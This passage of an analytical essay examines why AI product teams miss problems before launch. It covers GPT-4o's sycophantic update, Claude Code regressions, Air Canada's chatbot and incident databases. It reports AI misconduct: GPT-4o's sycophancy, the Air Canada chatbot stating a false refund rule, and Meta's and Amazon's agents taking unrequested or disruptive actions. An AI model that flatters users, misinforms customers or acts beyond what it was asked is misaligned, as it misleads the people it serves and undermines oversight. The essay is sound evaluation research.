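Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't tell the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, and neither the tests nor employees' use reproduced the problems. Employees were often using a different version from the public one. Anthropic has since decided to have more of them use the public version and to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever the prompt changes.

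Some testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update even though users approved of it, while Claude Code's users had doubts even though the tests looked fine. A team therefore can't settle such disagreements by always trusting one side, and has to read the conversations that caused the doubts.

### Sorting the gaps by cause

The gaps arose in different ways, and more elicitation would have helped with only some of them. Most of the labels below are open to some doubt:

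| Gap | Main cause | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in GPT-4o | Noticed but given too little weight | The testers complained about tone and didn't name sycophancy. |
| Claude Code's lower default | Noticed but given too little weight | The measured loss of quality was slight. |
| No notice before GPT-4o's withdrawal | Noticed but given too little weight | OpenAI knew of the attachment but perhaps not its strength. |
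| Air Canada's refund rule | Foreseeable but never asked about | Air Canada's testing isn't public. |
| Claude Code's length limits | Foreseeable but never asked about | Anthropic did test for lost quality, only not widely enough. |
| Bing's tone in long sessions | Visible only when people interact with the system | Testers could have held long conversations themselves. |
| Attachment to GPT-4o | Created by a use that developed after launch | Early testers already showed signs of it. |

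When a team has noticed a problem but given it too little weight, more interviews are unlikely to help much. The team needs a rule for what to do when a tester objects but the numbers look good, preferably one agreed on before there is pressure to meet a launch date.

Bing is a rather weak example of a gap that only interaction reveals. The omitted symptoms in the medical study by Bean and colleagues are a better example, and a pilot would probably have shown these omissions.

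Uses that develop after launch are the hardest to anticipate. OpenAI noted in May 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. A careful list of uses from 2024 could have been accurate when written and still given this use too little space. Developers can address this by reviewing usage logs every few months and asking which requirements each growing use would add.

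### The same warnings without hindsight

All of these gaps look easier to find now than they did at the time. Even if a hazard analysis of ChatGPT had included "users grieve when a model is withdrawn", that hazard would probably have been one of hundreds, as with the hiking assistant, and somebody would have had to delay a launch because of it.

On 2 August 2025, just before the GPT-5 launch, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 models, which the company had recently shut off. Less than two weeks later, the event looked like a preview of the backlash OpenAI faced over GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that many of the mourners had been easy to dismiss as eccentrics at the time.

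The testers' unease about the GPT-4o update raises a similar problem, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. Suppose that testers feel uneasy about half of all updates, that one update in ten goes badly, and that they feel uneasy about nine in ten of the bad ones. Then 18% of the updates that worried them would go badly, compared with 2% of the rest. In that case OpenAI should look into every warning, but cancelling the update would usually be wrong.

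Rerunning a test on the old product gives better evidence than arguing that somebody should have known. Anthropic had its automated code reviewer check the changes that contained the Claude Code bug. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code, but missed it with Opus 4.6. This test still involves some hindsight, because Opus 4.7 came out three weeks after the bug and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

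The 3% drop from the length limits calls for similar caution, because Anthropic was looking for a problem when it found that result. Someone who saw it before launch, next to several results that hadn't changed, might have attributed it to chance.

A claim that a method could have found a gap is strongest when a dated record exists from before the launch. By that standard, the case against OpenAI over sycophancy is fairly good, because the Model Spec and the testers' comments both predate the launch. Air Canada's refund rule was also in writing, but nothing shows that anyone there had connected it with the chatbot. The argument that Bing's testers should have held longer conversations rests mostly on hindsight.

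### Why public cases can't give a success rate

When a team finds a requirement in time, there is usually no incident to report. The number of public failures therefore doesn't show what share of the gaps a team found before launch. If one team finds 95 of its product's 100 gaps before launch and another finds five of ten, each then has five failures in public.

Alaska's court system provides a rare public example of a gap that a team found before launch. It spent over a year building a chatbot to help people deal with a dead relative's property. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that early versions offered condolences. People who tried the chatbot didn't want them, because everyone else in their lives was already offering them, so the team removed them. The team also found that the chatbot referred people to the alumni of an Alaskan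 law school that doesn't exist.

The article appeared before the chatbot's planned launch and is now in the AI Incident Database, so a researcher who counted entries without reading them could mistake successful testing for a failure. However, the team later cut its test questions from 91 to 16 because people had to check every answer. If the questions were a random sample of real ones, 16 correct answers would rule out only error rates above about 17%, while 91 would rule out those above about 3%.

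Counts of withdrawn products have the same weakness, so a high count isn't good evidence of poor preparation. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* summarises a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent, rising to 81% among those with the most mature governance. Careful companies may notice more problems and act on them sooner, and they may also run more agents.

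Chance also affects which cases become public. The refund rule is known because one customer kept a screenshot and pursued a claim for C$880. Most customers would probably have given up, and the chatbot's error would have cost them money without leaving any public record.

### Foreseeability in incident databases

Incident databases are meant to help companies learn from one another. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database and argued that companies keep making the same mistakes because, unlike in aviation, nobody collects them. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that members of the public submit cases and editors review them.

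No study of these databases seems to estimate what share of incidents the developers could have foreseen. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still "nascent". One approach it mentions is to have language models infer possible causes from incident reports, but the people who wrote those reports already knew the outcome.

The closest attempt may be *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*. Two of its researchers independently matched all 874 incidents that were in the database in January 2025 to kinds of failure they had drawn from developers' accounts. They worked in batches of 100 and resolved disagreements as they went. Like other comparisons of categories, this can't show whether anyone foresaw a particular incident. Air Canada's case, for example, would match a category as broad as "gives wrong information" whether or not anyone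 had foreseen it.

Incident reports also leave out much of the information needed for such a judgment. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public reports on agent incidents usually lack the model's reasoning and browsing history.

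Sometimes even the cause is in dispute. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* recounts a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had disrupted one of the company's cloud systems for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a wrongly configured role and said any developer tool could have caused the same problem. In November 2026, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* reported that Meta's agent had taken actions nobody had asked for. Employees feared that it was mixing up conversations from different accounts. The article was written that week, too early to cover Meta's response, so readers can't judge from it whether Meta gave those concerns too little weight.

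Without the lists that teams wrote before launch, researchers could start with product descriptions from that time, including those of products with no known incident. Experts would write a ranked list of, say, 20 likely failures for each product. Other people would then check whether the list described the failure that occurred in enough detail to write a requirement from it. The experts would need to be unfamiliar with the case. A recent language model couldn't replace them in the Air Canada chatbot case, because its training data almost certainly includes accounts of the refund.
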